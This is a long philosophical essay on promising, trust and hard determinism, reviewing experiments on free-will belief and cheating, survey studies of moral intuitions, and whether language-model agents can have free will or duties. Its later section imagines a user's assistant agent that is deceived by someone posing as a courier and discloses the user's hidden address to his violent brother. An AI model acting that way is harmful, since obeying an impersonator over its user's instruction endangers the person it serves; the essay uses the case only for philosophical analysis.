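Students might also have been worried about what the experimenters would think of them. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* describes a double-blind repetition of the American experiment, designed to remove this worry. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones. But keeping a promise to a stranger for an hour is different from keeping a friend's secret for a year. Ada will have many more opportunities to break her word than the students had, but she also cares about Ben and is much more likely to be found out.

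### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it doesn't change anyone's possible gains or losses. If all the students had cared only about money, their messages would have made no difference, because B would have taken the $14 whatever she had written, and an A who knew this would have opted out. Charness and Dufwenberg point out, though, that a promise is not entirely cheap talk for someone prone to guilt, because breaking it feels worse once the other person believes it.

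The form of the promise also matters. In *Broken Promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) let B send only a bare promise or nothing, rather than a message in her own words. Bare promises worked much less well, and people behaved much as they did when nobody could send a message. Perhaps a ready-made promise is so easy to send that it doesn't help us tell who will keep it or make the sender feel very committed. If so, Ben should give more weight to a promise in which Ada explains what she will do when his sister starts asking questions than to a quick "promise!" as she puts on her coat.

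A costly signal is one that people lose more by sending if they don't mean it. Suppose Ada offers to leave £500 with Ben's cousin, who will return it if the secret is still safe at the end of the year. She expects to lose the money only if she expects to tell. Ben might think keepers would make this offer with probability 0.6 and breakers with probability 0.1. Her offer would then raise his credence that she will keep the secret from 0.6 to 0.36 ÷ 0.40, or 0.9. Keepers are less likely to offer a deposit than to make a promise, but the offer is much better evidence because so few breakers would make it. The deposit would also give Ada a new reason to keep quiet.

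Nietzsche describes ancient debtors who pledged their freedom or their bodies to make creditors believe they would repay. Hobbes thought that every promise needed some such backing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his remark that nothing is more easily broken than a man's word, and that promises bind people through fear of what will happen if they break them. The experiments suggest that he exaggerated, since most of the students who promised kept their word without any such fear. If Ben demanded £500 from Ada, she could also reasonably complain that he was refusing to take her word.

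### Taking someone's word

Some philosophers think Ben's sums leave out what is special about being given someone's word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* uses an example from Kant. If you pack a suitcase in front of someone to make him think you are leaving, you give him misleading evidence, but you have not told him anything. If you say you are leaving, you ask him to take your word for it.

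Moran (2005), in *Getting told and being believed*, argues that being told something gives us a reason for belief that is different in kind from ordinary evidence. We depend on the assurance the speaker freely gives, and we believe her, which is more than believing that what she said is true. This seems right about promises. Suppose Ben overhears Ada telling someone else that she never repeats secrets, and so expects her to keep his. He has some evidence, but she has not assured him of anything. If she promises him directly and then tells, he can complain that she let him down. She might also feel slighted if he treated her promise as mere evidence and replied that he was now 73 percent confident she would keep it.

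But an assurance does not seem to make silence any more likely unless it is also a sign of silence or a cause of it. Suppose Ben knew that people who break promises make them just as often as people who keep them, and that promising never changes what anyone does. Ada's word would entitle him to complain if she told, but it would give him no more reason to expect her to stay silent. A defender of assurance could reply that someone who thinks of his friend in this way has already stopped believing her. That may be true, but it would still be unwise to believe a notorious gossip just because she had given her word. When Ben is deciding whether to warn his family, he needs to know how likely Ada is to tell, and her assurance helps with that only as evidence or as a motive, whatever it entitles him to hold her to afterwards.

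The distinction between trust and reliance raises a similar issue. Annette Baier held that trusting people means relying on their good will, and Richard Holton that it means relying on them from the participant stance, which P. F. Strawson described. In *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance*, Marušić finds these accounts puzzling because we rely on people when it is worthwhile, but we can't trust them for that reason. If a rich aunt offered Ben £1,000 not to warn his family, he could rely on Ada's silence to get the money, but he could not start trusting her for that reason. Marušić therefore takes reliance to be a kind of action and trust to be a belief held from the participant stance.

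Kelsall also rejects the common view that trust is reliance combined with higher expectations and a readiness to feel justifiably betrayed. Separating trust from reliance makes sense of cases where Ben has one without the other. He might trust Ada completely and still warn his family, because his brother is violent and even a small risk is too much. Or he might rely on her without trusting her, because he has nobody else to ask for help.

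Hard determinists seem able to give what Moran calls a "free assurance", though the word "free" may suggest otherwise. Giving an assurance seems to require only that Ada understands what she is saying, chooses to say it, and is answerable if it turns out to be false, and none of these conditions requires basic desert. Her promise to Ben meets them, but her words to the nurse as she came round from the anaesthetic do not.

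Betrayal is a harder case for a hard determinist. Ada's view rules out wanting her to suffer, but Ben could still be hurt and think she owed him her silence. Assurance and trust can therefore survive without basic desert, but they would be much harder to sustain if determinism also ruled out duty, because Ada would then owe Ben nothing.

### Three reasons to doubt a hard determinist

Ben may still feel that Ada's views make her word less reliable. Being a hard determinist might weaken her sense of duty, give her a ready excuse for breaking a promise, or change what she means when she says "I promise". These are separate worries, and one could apply to her even if another doesn't.

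A hard determinist who thinks that nobody owes anybody anything may lack the motive that Vanberg found. If she lacked it entirely, she might behave like the students with new partners, who rolled about 54 percent of the time rather than 73 percent. But Ada gives up desert and keeps duty, so this worry applies to her only if someone like Haji has persuaded her to give up duty too. Even then, she might keep quiet because she is fond of Ben.

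The excuse could tempt someone who still believes in duty. Ada may think she ought to keep quiet but expect to forgive herself if she doesn't, since she can say she couldn't help it. On Charness and Dufwenberg's account, this would lower her sensitivity to guilt. The student in the earlier example has a sensitivity of 0.6 and thinks her partner puts the probability that she will roll at 0.8. If the excuse reduces her sensitivity by a quarter, to 0.45, her guilt falls from $4.80 to $3.60, and she takes the money. A student whose sensitivity was 2 would roll either way, so the excuse would matter mainly to people already close to breaking their word. The excuse is also less convenient for Ada than it looks, because Ben does not have to accept it, and she would have to accept it from anyone who betrayed her. Psychologists have tried to measure whether doubts about free will make people behave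 worse.

Finally, Ada might be dutiful and hard on herself but mean less by "I promise" than Ben thinks, perhaps only that she now intends to keep quiet and expects that she will. Her promise would then be weaker evidence that she will keep the secret. Ben assumed that half of all breakers would feel too uneasy to promise, but someone who takes the words so lightly would feel less uneasy. If that raised the chance that a breaker would promise from 0.5 to 0.9, his credence would return to 0.6. Ada knows how Ben will understand her, though, so she could not honestly use the words in a weaker sense without telling him. He can also ask her whether she would still feel bound if she stopped wanting to keep the secret.

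### Locke on the oaths of atheists

John Locke drew a similar conclusion about atheists, who also held an unpopular opinion. In *A Letter concerning Toleration* (1689), he defends religious freedom but refuses it to atheists, arguing that promises, covenants and oaths "can have no hold upon an atheist". Locke thought atheists had no motive to keep rules because they did not fear divine punishment (Goldie 2010, *Locke on Religious Toleration*). Spinoza and the French philosopher Pierre Bayle disagreed.

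Locke's argument is about whether promises affect what people do. He removes one motive for keeping a promise, fear of God, and concludes that no other is strong enough. Some students in the experiments may have feared God, but a dislike of breaking their word or disappointing others would be enough to explain what they did. Ben would be making the same mistake if he concluded that Ada has no motive to keep her word because she doesn't think she would deserve blame for breaking it.

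Locke had a better argument about Catholics. According to Goldie, he objected to them partly because he believed they held that "faith need not be kept with heretics", and his position implied that Catholics could be tolerated if they gave up this doctrine and the pope's claim to depose heretic princes. A heretic would be right to worry about a promise from someone who held this doctrine, because it is about promises and exempts the one he is relying on. Hard determinism has no such exemption. Ben would have much more reason to worry if Ada told him that a promise doesn't count when earlier causes determined the person who made it.

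Refusing the oaths of atheists also excludes only the honest ones, since a dishonest atheist can swear on the Bible and give evidence. Ben should be careful not to penalize Ada for her honesty in the same way. If she told him she was a hard determinist before she made her promise, she volunteered a reason to doubt her that a friend planning to betray him would probably have kept to herself.

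## Experiments on belief in free will, honesty and blame

Ben worries that hard determinism might weaken Ada's sense of duty or give her an excuse for breaking her word. These are claims about how people behave, so psychologists can test them. In *The Value of Believing in Free Will*, Vohs and Schooler (2008) led students to doubt free will and then gave them a chance to cheat.

In the first experiment, 30 students read one of two passages by the biologist Francis Crick. One said that free will is an illusion, and the other discussed consciousness without mentioning free will. The students then did 20 sums in their heads at a computer. The experimenters told them that a fault would make the answers appear on the screen, that pressing the space bar would prevent this, and that they should solve the problems honestly. Students who had read that free will is an illusion let the answer appear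 14 times on average, compared with about 10 times for the others.

A student who did nothing counted as cheating in this test, so the passage may have made people passive instead of dishonest. Vohs and Schooler therefore ran a second experiment, with 122 students, in which cheating took some effort. Some students thought about 15 deterministic statements for a minute each, such as the claim that we are "biological computers". Others thought about statements in favour of free will, or about neutral facts such as how many countries grow sugar. All three groups then tried 15 difficult problems, marked their own answers, shredded the answer sheets, and paid themselves $1 for each correct answer while the experimenter was out of the room. Students who had read the deterministic statements took more money on average than the other two groups. They also took more than students who read the same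 statements but had their answers marked by the experimenter, so the statements had not just made them better at the problems.

Because the students had shredded their answers, Vohs and Schooler knew only how much each small group took in total. They acknowledge that one or two people in each group may have done all the cheating. The published paper analysed the results as 119 observations, but a corrected version uses only 72. In the corrected version, differences as large as those among the five sets of students would arise by chance nearly 7 percent of the time, which just misses the usual 5 percent standard. The difference between the students who could cheat after reading the deterministic statements and everyone else still meets that standard.

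Baumeister, Masicampo and DeWall studied helping and aggression in *Prosocial Benefits of Feeling Free* (2009). In one experiment, people who had read statements against free will said they were less willing to help others. In another, the experimenters did not try to change anyone's beliefs, and people who already doubted free will helped less. In a third, participants prepared food for a stranger who they knew disliked spicy dishes, and those led to doubt free will added more hot sauce.

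### The replications

Psychologists usually report such results as effect sizes, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. In *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?*, Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues (2020) calculate that Crick's passage lowered belief in free will by 1.20 in the first experiment and raised cheating by 0.88. If the scores follow bell curves, an effect size of 0.88 means that a random student who read the passage would cheat more than one from the other group about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the passage had no effect.

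The Reproducibility Project, which repeated 100 published psychology studies, reported in 2015 that it had failed to reproduce this result. Arguments against free will changed neither people's beliefs nor how much they cheated. In *Many Labs 5*, Buttrick and colleagues (2020) tested whether this was because participants had found the passage hard to understand or because the questionnaire had measured their beliefs badly. They gave some of their 621 participants an easier text and a better questionnaire. The changes made no difference. With all the participants combined, the effect was 0.064 on belief and 0.076 on cheating, both consistent with zero. The upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for cheating was 0.22, a quarter of the original effect.

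Nadelhoffer and colleagues ran five online studies, with between 162 and 982 participants. Belief in free will did not measurably fall in the first three, but it fell by 0.13 and 0.15 on the main questionnaire in the last two, which were much larger. Three of the studies also let people cheat by overstating their score on a 15-question test. In all three, people who had read material against free will claimed slightly fewer correct answers than the others, though these differences may have been due to chance. The last study is the most informative because participants' belief in free will fell and they still did not cheat more, claiming 9.88 correct answers on average, compared with 10.11 in the control group.

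People in these studies had less reason to cheat than those in the original. Students in Vohs and Schooler's study could take a dollar for each answer they falsely claimed. In the online studies, only the ten highest scorers won a $10 bonus, so a small lie would usually have gained nothing. This may explain some of the difference in results, but not why belief in free will changed so little.

*Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, including Schooler, 2022) combined the results of 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. The table gives the average effects of reading or watching something against free will. Journals prefer statistically significant results, and small studies tend to reach significance only when their results are large. This can inflate the averages, so the last column gives estimates that correct for it.

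| Outcome | Average effect | After correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief in free will | −0.29 | −0.31 to −0.33 |
| Belief in determinism | 0.17 | 0.06 to 0.13 |
| Antisocial conduct and attitudes | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Cheating alone | 0.39 (not significant) | 0.00 |
| Punishing others | −0.15 (not significant) | 0.00 |

The experiments changed people's belief in free will, but only slightly. An effect of 0.29 means there is about a 58 percent chance that a random person who had read a text against free will would believe in it less than a random person who had not. The apparent effect on conduct came mainly from small studies. It averaged 0.50 in published experiments and 0.15 in unpublished ones, although this gap could be due to chance. The corrected figure for cheating is less certain than it looks, because only eight experiments measured cheating and correction methods work poorly with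 so few.

Genschow and colleagues conclude that there is too little evidence of an effect on conduct, which is weaker than concluding that there is no effect. If a text hardly changes what people believe, its effect on what they do is likely to be even smaller, and so very hard to detect. Nadelhoffer and colleagues estimate that researchers would need more than 1,500 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.10 reliably.

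The texts also made people believe more in fate and less in dualism, the view that the mind is separate from the body. If some readers did behave worse, that may be because they accepted the idle argument and concluded that it made no difference what they did. Ada rejects that argument, so Ben could learn little about her from such a result.

### Ada's settled conviction

Genschow and colleagues list experiments published up to July 2019, and none of them measured whether people kept their promises. The closest outcomes were cheating, helping and cooperation. A direct test would be fairly easy with Vanberg's promise game. After the students exchanged messages, researchers could have half of them read Crick's passage before the choosers decided whether to roll the die. If doubting free will weakens people's commitment to their own word, the passage should reduce how much more often choosers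 roll with partners they made promises to than with new partners. If it only makes people more selfish, choosers should also roll less often with new partners.

In the meantime, Ben could try using the figures for cheating. After Ada's promise, his credence that she would keep his secret was about 0.80. Suppose that people's motivation to keep a secret follows a bell curve, and that the 80 percent above a certain point keep it. If doubting free will moved the curve down by 0.39 standard deviations (the uncorrected average for cheating), 67 percent would still be above that point. If it moved the curve down by 0.076 (the Many Labs estimate), 78 percent would be. So Ben should lower his credence to 0.67 on the most pessimistic of these averages, but only to 0.78 on the Many Labs estimate.

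Even the smaller reduction might be a mistake, because these experiments study people who have just read something. Ada has held her view for years and has thought about what follows from it. Her belief could therefore affect her conduct more, since people are more likely to act on firm beliefs than on weak ones. Genschow and colleagues point out that firm beliefs are also the hardest to change in a laboratory, and that people who meet arguments against free will repeatedly might react differently from people who meet them once. But Ada has also had time to decide that she still has duties, which a student who has just read Crick probably hasn't.

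Research on settled beliefs is closer to Ada's case, but there is much less of it. Damien Crone and Neil Levy, quoted on the blog Why Evolution Is True in *New study* (2018), said they knew of only one earlier study that had compared settled beliefs about free will with moral behaviour, the 2009 experiment in which people who already doubted free will helped less. Their own four studies found no such link, according to Nadelhoffer and colleagues. In *Many Labs 5*, too, people with weaker belief in free will were no more likely to cheat.

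Later evidence about helping is more favourable to the original claim. FORRT's *Prosocial Benefits of Feeling Free*, an entry in a database of replications, describes a 2023 paper by Genschow in which people who believed more strongly in free will were again more willing to help. But according to that paper's title, belief in dualism predicted helping best. Perhaps religious people are more likely both to believe in a soul and to say they would help. That would produce the same pattern even if doubting free will had never made anyone less helpful.

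A questionnaire about free will also cannot distinguish Ada, who no longer believes in desert but still believes in duty, from someone who feels that nothing she does matters, because both could get the same low score.

If Ben knows how Ada has behaved since she became a hard determinist, her behavior is better evidence than these experiments. Suppose she has kept her friends' secrets for ten years while believing that nobody deserves blame. Her record already reflects any effect the belief has on her. If Ben based his estimate of her reliability on that record and then lowered it because of her philosophy, he would count that effect twice. A small reduction might be reasonable if he had based the estimate on how his friends in general behave.

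### Would people blame less?

D'Holbach hoped that determinism would make people kinder to wrongdoers. The experiments support this hope little more than they support Ben's worry. Across nine experiments, arguments against free will reduced people's wish to punish by 0.15 on average, which could easily be due to chance. Genschow and colleagues also mention a study of professional judges, who believed less in free will after reading a text against it but did not judge cases differently.

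These people may have kept punishing because they did not think determinism excuses anyone. Libertarians and hard determinists have often assumed that incompatibilism is the common-sense view and that compatibilists have to explain it away. Eddy Nahmias and colleagues tested this assumption in *Is Incompatibilism Intuitive?* (2006) by describing deterministic worlds to people who had not studied the free will debate.

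In one of their stories, a supercomputer has complete information about the laws of nature and the state of the world. Long before a man named Jeremy is born, it deduces that he will rob a bank on a certain day, and he does. Most participants said that Jeremy robbed the bank of his own free will and was to blame. Most also thought he acted freely in versions where he saved a child or went jogging.

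This story may have made people think more about prediction than about determinism. Another of the stories avoids this problem by having the universe restart again and again from the same conditions and with the same laws. A woman named Jill steals a necklace every time, unlike Alice, whose choice varied when God replayed it. Most participants still held Jill responsible.

Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe got a different answer by asking a more general question. In *Moral Responsibility and Determinism* (2007), they described two universes. In Universe A, earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including every human decision. In Universe B, this is true of everything except human decisions. Most participants thought our universe is more like B. When Nichols and Knobe asked whether anyone in Universe A could be fully morally responsible for what they do, most said no.

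Other participants read about Bill, a man in Universe A who is attracted to his secretary and decides that he can be with her only if he kills his wife and three children. He burns down the house with them inside. Most of these participants said that Bill was fully morally responsible, although most of those asked the general question said that nobody in Universe A could be.

Nichols and Knobe suspected that anger had distorted the judgments about Bill. They asked participants about a rape and a case of tax evasion, both in a deterministic universe. Participants were much more willing to hold the rapist responsible than the tax evader. But anger can't explain why people thought Jeremy went jogging freely. Adam Feltz and Florian Cova later combined the results of many such studies and found that emotion made only a small difference.

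It is also unclear which answer we should trust. A compatibilist can say that people have learned a good deal about excuses by accepting and rejecting them since childhood, and that they use this knowledge when they judge a particular person. An incompatibilist can say that people see the implications of determinism more clearly when they aren't thinking about a murdered family. Both accounts fit the results. In practice, Ben can expect his friends to say that nobody in a deterministic world would be responsible for anything, and then to be furious when they hear what Ada did at the party.

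### Other countries

Most of the early participants were American students. In *Is Belief in Free Will a Cultural Universal?* (2010), Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues put the general question to students in the United States, India, Hong Kong and Colombia. In all four places, most said that our universe is not deterministic and that nobody could be fully responsible in a deterministic one. This suggests that the American answers did not come only from a Christian or Western idea of the will, although university students in different countries may have more in common with one another than with other people in their own countries.

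In 2019, Ivar Hannikainen and colleagues surveyed people in many more countries and asked about particular wrongdoers. Participants generally held a wrongdoer responsible even if he could not have done otherwise or was not the ultimate source of what he did. American, European and Middle Eastern participants were still somewhat more willing to blame an agent who was the source of the act, but this mattered much less to Asian participants. In every region, people who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to say that determinism rules out free will.

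Together, the two surveys suggest that the contrast Nichols and Knobe found is not limited to the United States. The result about reflective thinking supports incompatibilism only weakly, because most professional philosophers lean towards compatibilism, and they have presumably reflected on the question for longer than anyone in the survey.

### Determinism and being bypassed

Nahmias and Dylan Murray argued that many people who seem to be incompatibilists mistakenly think determinism means that causes bypass what a person believes, wants and decides. If it did, Ada would have told the secret whatever she had decided. Compatibilists would agree that nobody is responsible in such a world. But determinism does not imply that causes bypass our decisions, and people who think it does have accepted something very like the idle argument that Chrysippus answered.

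Murray and Nahmias tested their explanation by asking participants whether they agreed, for example, that people's decisions in the universe described have no effect on what they end up doing. Most of those who agreed with such statements denied that people there could be free or responsible, while most of those who disagreed said that people there could be. Nichols and Knobe's description of Universe A seemed especially likely to produce the misunderstanding, perhaps because the phrase "had to happen", used there of each decision, sounds like fatalism.

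David Rose and Nichols replied in *The Lesson of Bypassing* (2013) that Murray and Nahmias may have confused cause and effect. People may think that a real decision has to be undetermined, and so that no one in Universe A ever makes one. They would then naturally agree that decisions have no effect there, but that belief would not be why they deny responsibility. Rose and Nichols found that participants did tend to deny that people in a deterministic universe make decisions, and their statistical analysis fitted this explanation better than Murray and Nahmias's.

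Statistical analysis can't firmly establish which belief came first when people gave all their answers at the same time. The two explanations also differ less than they seem to. If people think nobody in a deterministic world decides anything, compatibilists will say this is a mistake too, since Ada at the party plainly weighed the joke against the friendship and chose the joke. Rose and Nichols would answer that this assumes the compatibilist's meaning of "chose". Interpreting the survey therefore raises the same dispute it was supposed to help settle, but about deciding instead of responsibility.

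Compatibilist answers may also rest on a misunderstanding. Nadelhoffer, Rose and others have found that many participants who call a determined agent free also say that there was some chance he would do otherwise. They seem to have assumed that more than one outcome was possible, although the story ruled this out. If so, they were not imagining a determined agent, and their answers don't show that they think such an agent can be responsible. Researchers can exclude everyone who fails a comprehension test, but those who remain may be unusually careful readers whose opinions differ from most people's.

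### What intuitions can settle

Surveys can test what philosophers say about common sense, and they make any simple claim about it hard to defend. People don't start out as consistent libertarians or consistent compatibilists, so neither side can use common sense as an argument against the other. This doesn't show which side is right, because common intuitions can be wrong. Many people, for example, expect a ball that rolls out of a curved tube to keep curving, but it moves in a straight line.

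Intuitions matter more in philosophy than in physics because some philosophical arguments depend on them. Pereboom's argument, for example, requires readers to judge that Plum is not responsible when neuroscientists control his reasoning. If readers judge this because they imagine that the neuroscientists bypassed Plum's own thinking, their judgment gives no reason to excuse an ordinary murderer, whose thinking nobody bypassed. If they make the same judgment while understanding that Plum reasoned and acted on his reasons, Pereboom's argument is stronger. A careful experiment could show which of these explains their judgment.

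Such surveys are least helpful about basic desert, because people may mean several things when they call Jeremy blameworthy. They may think that he should give the money back, that the bank's staff can fairly be angry with him, or that the police should lock him up before he robs another bank. Ada could agree about returning the money and locking him up, and Pereboom would allow the staff to protest. To find out whether people disagree with Ada, an experimenter would have to ask whether Jeremy should suffer even if his suffering would do nobody any good.

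## Whether an artificial agent can bear duties

Participants in the surveys about free will had to imagine an agent whose every act follows from earlier conditions. Engineers can now build something close to one. A language model is a program that continues a text by predicting its next token, a word or part of a word. An artificial agent is a larger program that contains such a model, makes plans, uses tools such as email and databases, and acts on the results.

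Suppose Ben, who is still hiding from his violent brother, uses an artificial agent to answer his messages. He tells it not to give anyone his address. His brother writes, pretending to be a courier with a parcel, and the agent sends him the address. If Ada had done this, Ben would think she had failed in a duty and perhaps deserved blame. He may hesitate to think the same of the agent, because it is only a machine doing what its program makes it do. But if determinism is true, prior causes similarly make Ada do what she does.

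### How a language model is determined

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain what happens each time a model produces a token.

1. Training has left the model with a very large set of numbers, its weights, which stay fixed while people use it.
2. The model combines the weights with the text so far and computes a score for every token it could produce.
3. A formula turns the scores into probabilities.
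4. A procedure called a decoder picks one token and adds it to the text, and the calculation begins again.

In their example, a customer service agent has four possible next steps. Looking up the order scores 2.5, passing the case to a human 1.35, asking for clarification 1.0 and refusing the request −1.0. The formula raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, which gives probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019 respectively. If the weights, the text and the way the computer does the arithmetic stay the same, so do the probabilities.

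The decoder can take the most probable token, in which case the agent always looks up the order. Or it can draw a number between 0 and 1. The agent then looks up the order if the number is below 0.637, passes the case on if it is between 0.637 and 0.839, and so on. The draw usually comes from a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic procedure that turns a starting value, called a seed, into a long series of irregular numbers. If engineers restore the seed along with everything else, the decoder draws the same number and the agent takes the same step.

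People who use these systems rarely see this regularity. A company usually processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect how the computer rounds its results. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer then changes too. Ben could therefore ask the same question twice and get two different answers, even from a decoder that never draws random numbers. He can't predict the answer because he doesn't know who else is using the service, but that doesn't show the answer is undetermined, just as chaos doesn't show that the weather is undetermined.

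### Adding chance

Engineers could make the draw truly random by taking its numbers from, say, radioactive decay, whose timing is undetermined on the usual reading of quantum mechanics. If they did, and the assistant had a 0.43 chance of sending the address, more than one future would be open when the brother's message arrived. Yet nobody would say that the assistant was blameless last week but could deserve blame now that it has a new generator. Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that randomness brings "indeterminacy, not authorship".

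Van Inwagen raised the same worry about Alice in his replay argument. Philosophers can dispute whether chance settled what she did, but not whether it settled what the assistant did, because engineers built randomness into the assistant.

Libertarians do not claim that chance alone makes an agent free. The assistant resembles Kane's businesswoman slightly more than a coin does, because the random draw matters most when the model's scores for two actions are nearly equal. But the businesswoman is trying to do both of the things she is torn between, and it is far from clear that the assistant is trying to do either. A libertarian who denies that the assistant is free therefore has to explain what trying involves, and a compatibilist needs to know that too.

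### List's three conditions

Christian List (2025) argues in *Can AI systems have free will?* that we should not look for free will in a machine's algorithms. He sets three conditions for free will that he considers necessary and jointly sufficient.

1. Intentional agency: the system pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. Alternative possibilities: it has different courses of action to choose from.
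3. Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

Someone who plans a crime normally meets all three, and a sleepwalker does not. List judges whether a machine meets them by asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to describe it in these terms. He adapts this method from Daniel Dennett, who held that something is by definition an intentional system if we can usefully predict it in a wide range of cases by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. List treats successful explanations only as evidence that the machine meets all three, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but is not what makes her able to.

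Critics say that language models have no beliefs, since they give inconsistent answers to different prompts and may only reproduce statistical patterns. List replies, following Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, that an accurate picture of the world would help a model predict text, so training might produce states that work as beliefs. Whether it has is largely an empirical question. He cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found that language models contain representations of space and time, and that these representations stayed stable when the wording of the prompts changed.

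For List, whether an agent has alternatives depends on the level of description. A full description of the computer that runs Ben's assistant, including every logic gate and the seed, allows only one next step. A description of the assistant as an agent might mention only a message from a courier, an instruction about privacy and the goal of being helpful. At that level, the assistant could either send the address or withhold it. List thinks that free will requires only agent-level possibilities, and that these are real because our best explanations of agents presuppose them. When political scientists explain why people voted for one party, they assume that those people could have voted for another.

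An incompatibilist will object that leaving out details does not make more than one future possible. If a coin is lying heads up under a cup, the description "there is a coin under the cup" allows tails, but lifting the cup will still reveal heads. List can answer that we need alternative possibilities to explain agents but not to explain the coin. The same dispute arises about people. Ada, who thinks blame requires the strong "can", will deny that List's alternatives are enough for her or for the assistant.

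Under List's test, a mental state controls an action if the agent would not have acted without it and would also have acted with it in similar circumstances. His intention to vote yes in a committee passes, because he raises his arm when he has that intention and not otherwise. An exact pattern of firing neurons fails, because he would also have raised his arm if the pattern had been slightly different.

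The same test separates two ways in which the assistant might have gone wrong. If it sends the address to almost anyone who mentions a parcel because it overvalues being helpful, then its goals explain what it did. If its goals are unchanged and it sends the address on one draw in 500, those goals do not explain the slip, and List's conditions imply that the assistant did not control it. Hume would probably have agreed, since such a slip shows little about the assistant's lasting traits.

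List does not want to ascribe free will to thermostats or chess computers. A mechanical explanation of a thermostat is just as good as saying that it "believes" the room is too cold and "chooses" to turn on the heating, and it is simpler. He ascribes free will only where treating the system as an agent explains its behaviour clearly better. This would include a system so complex that other explanations are practically infeasible. But what is feasible depends on who is explaining, and an intelligence like Laplace's could predict Ada's behaviour without mentioning her beliefs. List therefore needs his claim that explanations are only evidence of agency. Otherwise, Ada would lose her free will once a neuroscientist could do the same.

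On List's account, a free agent can be predictable. His friends know that he will order a non-alcoholic drink, and the choice is still up to him. A free agent also doesn't have to be conscious or always active. An assistant that does nothing until someone writes to it may be like a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant.

List aims to supply criteria, not to settle whether any current system meets them. He holds that free will is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, which also requires moral agency. Moral agency includes moral cognition, the capacity to think in moral terms. Great apes plausibly have free will in his sense but largely lack this capacity. The same might be true of the assistant, in which case it would bear little or no blame for sending the address, even if it did so freely.

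### Martela's agents and the question of consciousness

Frank Martela, a Finnish philosopher and psychology researcher, argues in *Artificial intelligence and free will* (2025) that agents built on language models have "functional free will", meaning that we can understand and predict them only by supposing that they have goals, face alternatives and act on their intentions. List avoids making this claim about current systems. Martela does not claim that the agents are conscious, or that they have "physical free will", in which intentions would alter physical chains of causes. List would drop this contrast between functional and physical free will because it makes the functional kind sound lesser.

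Martela examines Voyager, which uses a language model to play the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, a fictitious assassin drone. Such agents set themselves goals, break them into plans and refine their tactics as they see the results. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Has Crossed a Philosophical Threshold*, Martela argues that they have genuine alternatives partly because they make different choices in similar situations. He accepts that they have less freedom than people to choose their overall purposes, but regards this as a difference of degree.

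The planning is better evidence than the varied choices, because random sampling in decoding produces variety whether or not the agent has any goals. Voyager is also a better example than the drone, which is fictitious and does whatever its inventor says it does, even if Martela gives it only the cognitive abilities of existing drones.

Two philosophers at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran think the difference in overall purposes is one of kind. In *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, they argue that List's conditions describe only functional autonomy, the ability to pursue fixed ends flexibly without a human stepping in. The free will that responsibility needs, on their account, also requires the ability to revise those ends in light of values. They claim that this takes consciousness and emotions such as guilt and pride, because nothing matters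 to a system that feels nothing. In their view, moral responsibility also requires sensitivity to norms and the ability to reflect on reasons.

Some of this criticism does not apply to List. The paper says he treats descriptions of agents as merely convenient summaries, but he argues that beliefs and goals can be the real causes of action. He also agrees that his conditions are not enough for responsibility. The remaining disagreement is about whether responsibility requires feeling. *Moral Agency in Silico* (Porter, 2024) suggests that it may not, and that systems able to reason about themselves can have some degree of free will.

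Feeling clearly matters for basic desert, because if the assistant cannot suffer, it makes no sense to ask whether it deserves to. The case that duty requires feeling is weaker. A company feels nothing, yet most people think it can owe a customer a refund, and List compares artificial agents with companies for similar reasons. But a company acts through people who have feelings and understand what a refund is, so the comparison does not show that a machine without such people could owe anything.

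### Responding to reasons

Fischer and Ravizza's test for reasons-responsiveness keeps the process behind an action the same and varies the reasons. For people this is a thought experiment, since nobody can put Ada back at the party with one fact changed. Engineers can run the test on a language model by restoring the weights and the seed and changing one sentence of the brother's message, so that he claims to be an ambulance driver or accidentally reveals his real name. If the assistant tells him where Ben is in the first case but refuses in the second, its conduct varies with the reasons in a pattern that people can understand.

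Keshet denies that language models respond to reasons, however sensible their answers look. His argument goes roughly as follows.

1. Only an agent that can commit itself to what it does can be morally responsible.
2. Such an agent must have states that mean something to it, and must be able to regard its actions as its own.
3. Language models lack both.
4. So they are not morally responsible.

Keshet illustrates the requirement about meaning with a thermometer. The reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and a thermometer with a wrong reading is faulty, not mistaken. He thinks the words of a language model have only this borrowed meaning. The model may produce a claim that people ought to keep promises in one conversation and a justification for breaking them in another, with no capacity to reconcile the two. Keshet does not base his objection on the model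 being determined, and he says his view is consistent with compatibilism.

Part of his case rests on describing training as predicting the next token in text that people wrote, without any sampling of the model's own answers. This fits the first stage of training, but developers commonly add another, in which the model produces answers and they reinforce the better ones. What the model writes then partly reflects standards of good conduct as well as patterns in text, though this does not prove that the words mean anything to it.

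Keshet also contrasts statistical correlations with control by reasons, but one does not seem to rule out the other. A neuroscientist could describe what happened in Ada's brain without mentioning any reason, and compatibilists would still say that she acted for one. Keshet's claim about meaning is harder to answer, because it is unclear how a machine could show that its states meant something to it.

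*Beyond Personhood* (2024) sketches how someone might argue the other side. A model arguably faces a morally significant choice between two texts each time a person prompts it, can evaluate which is better, and so controls which it produces. The step from evaluating to controlling is doubtful. A model may answer correctly that giving Ben's address to a stranger would be wrong, and then give it to a stranger with a parcel. One such failure would prove little, since Ada also knew better at the party. But if the model's correct answers hardly ever affected what it did, they would be poor evidence that it could act on moral reasons.

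### What a duty would require

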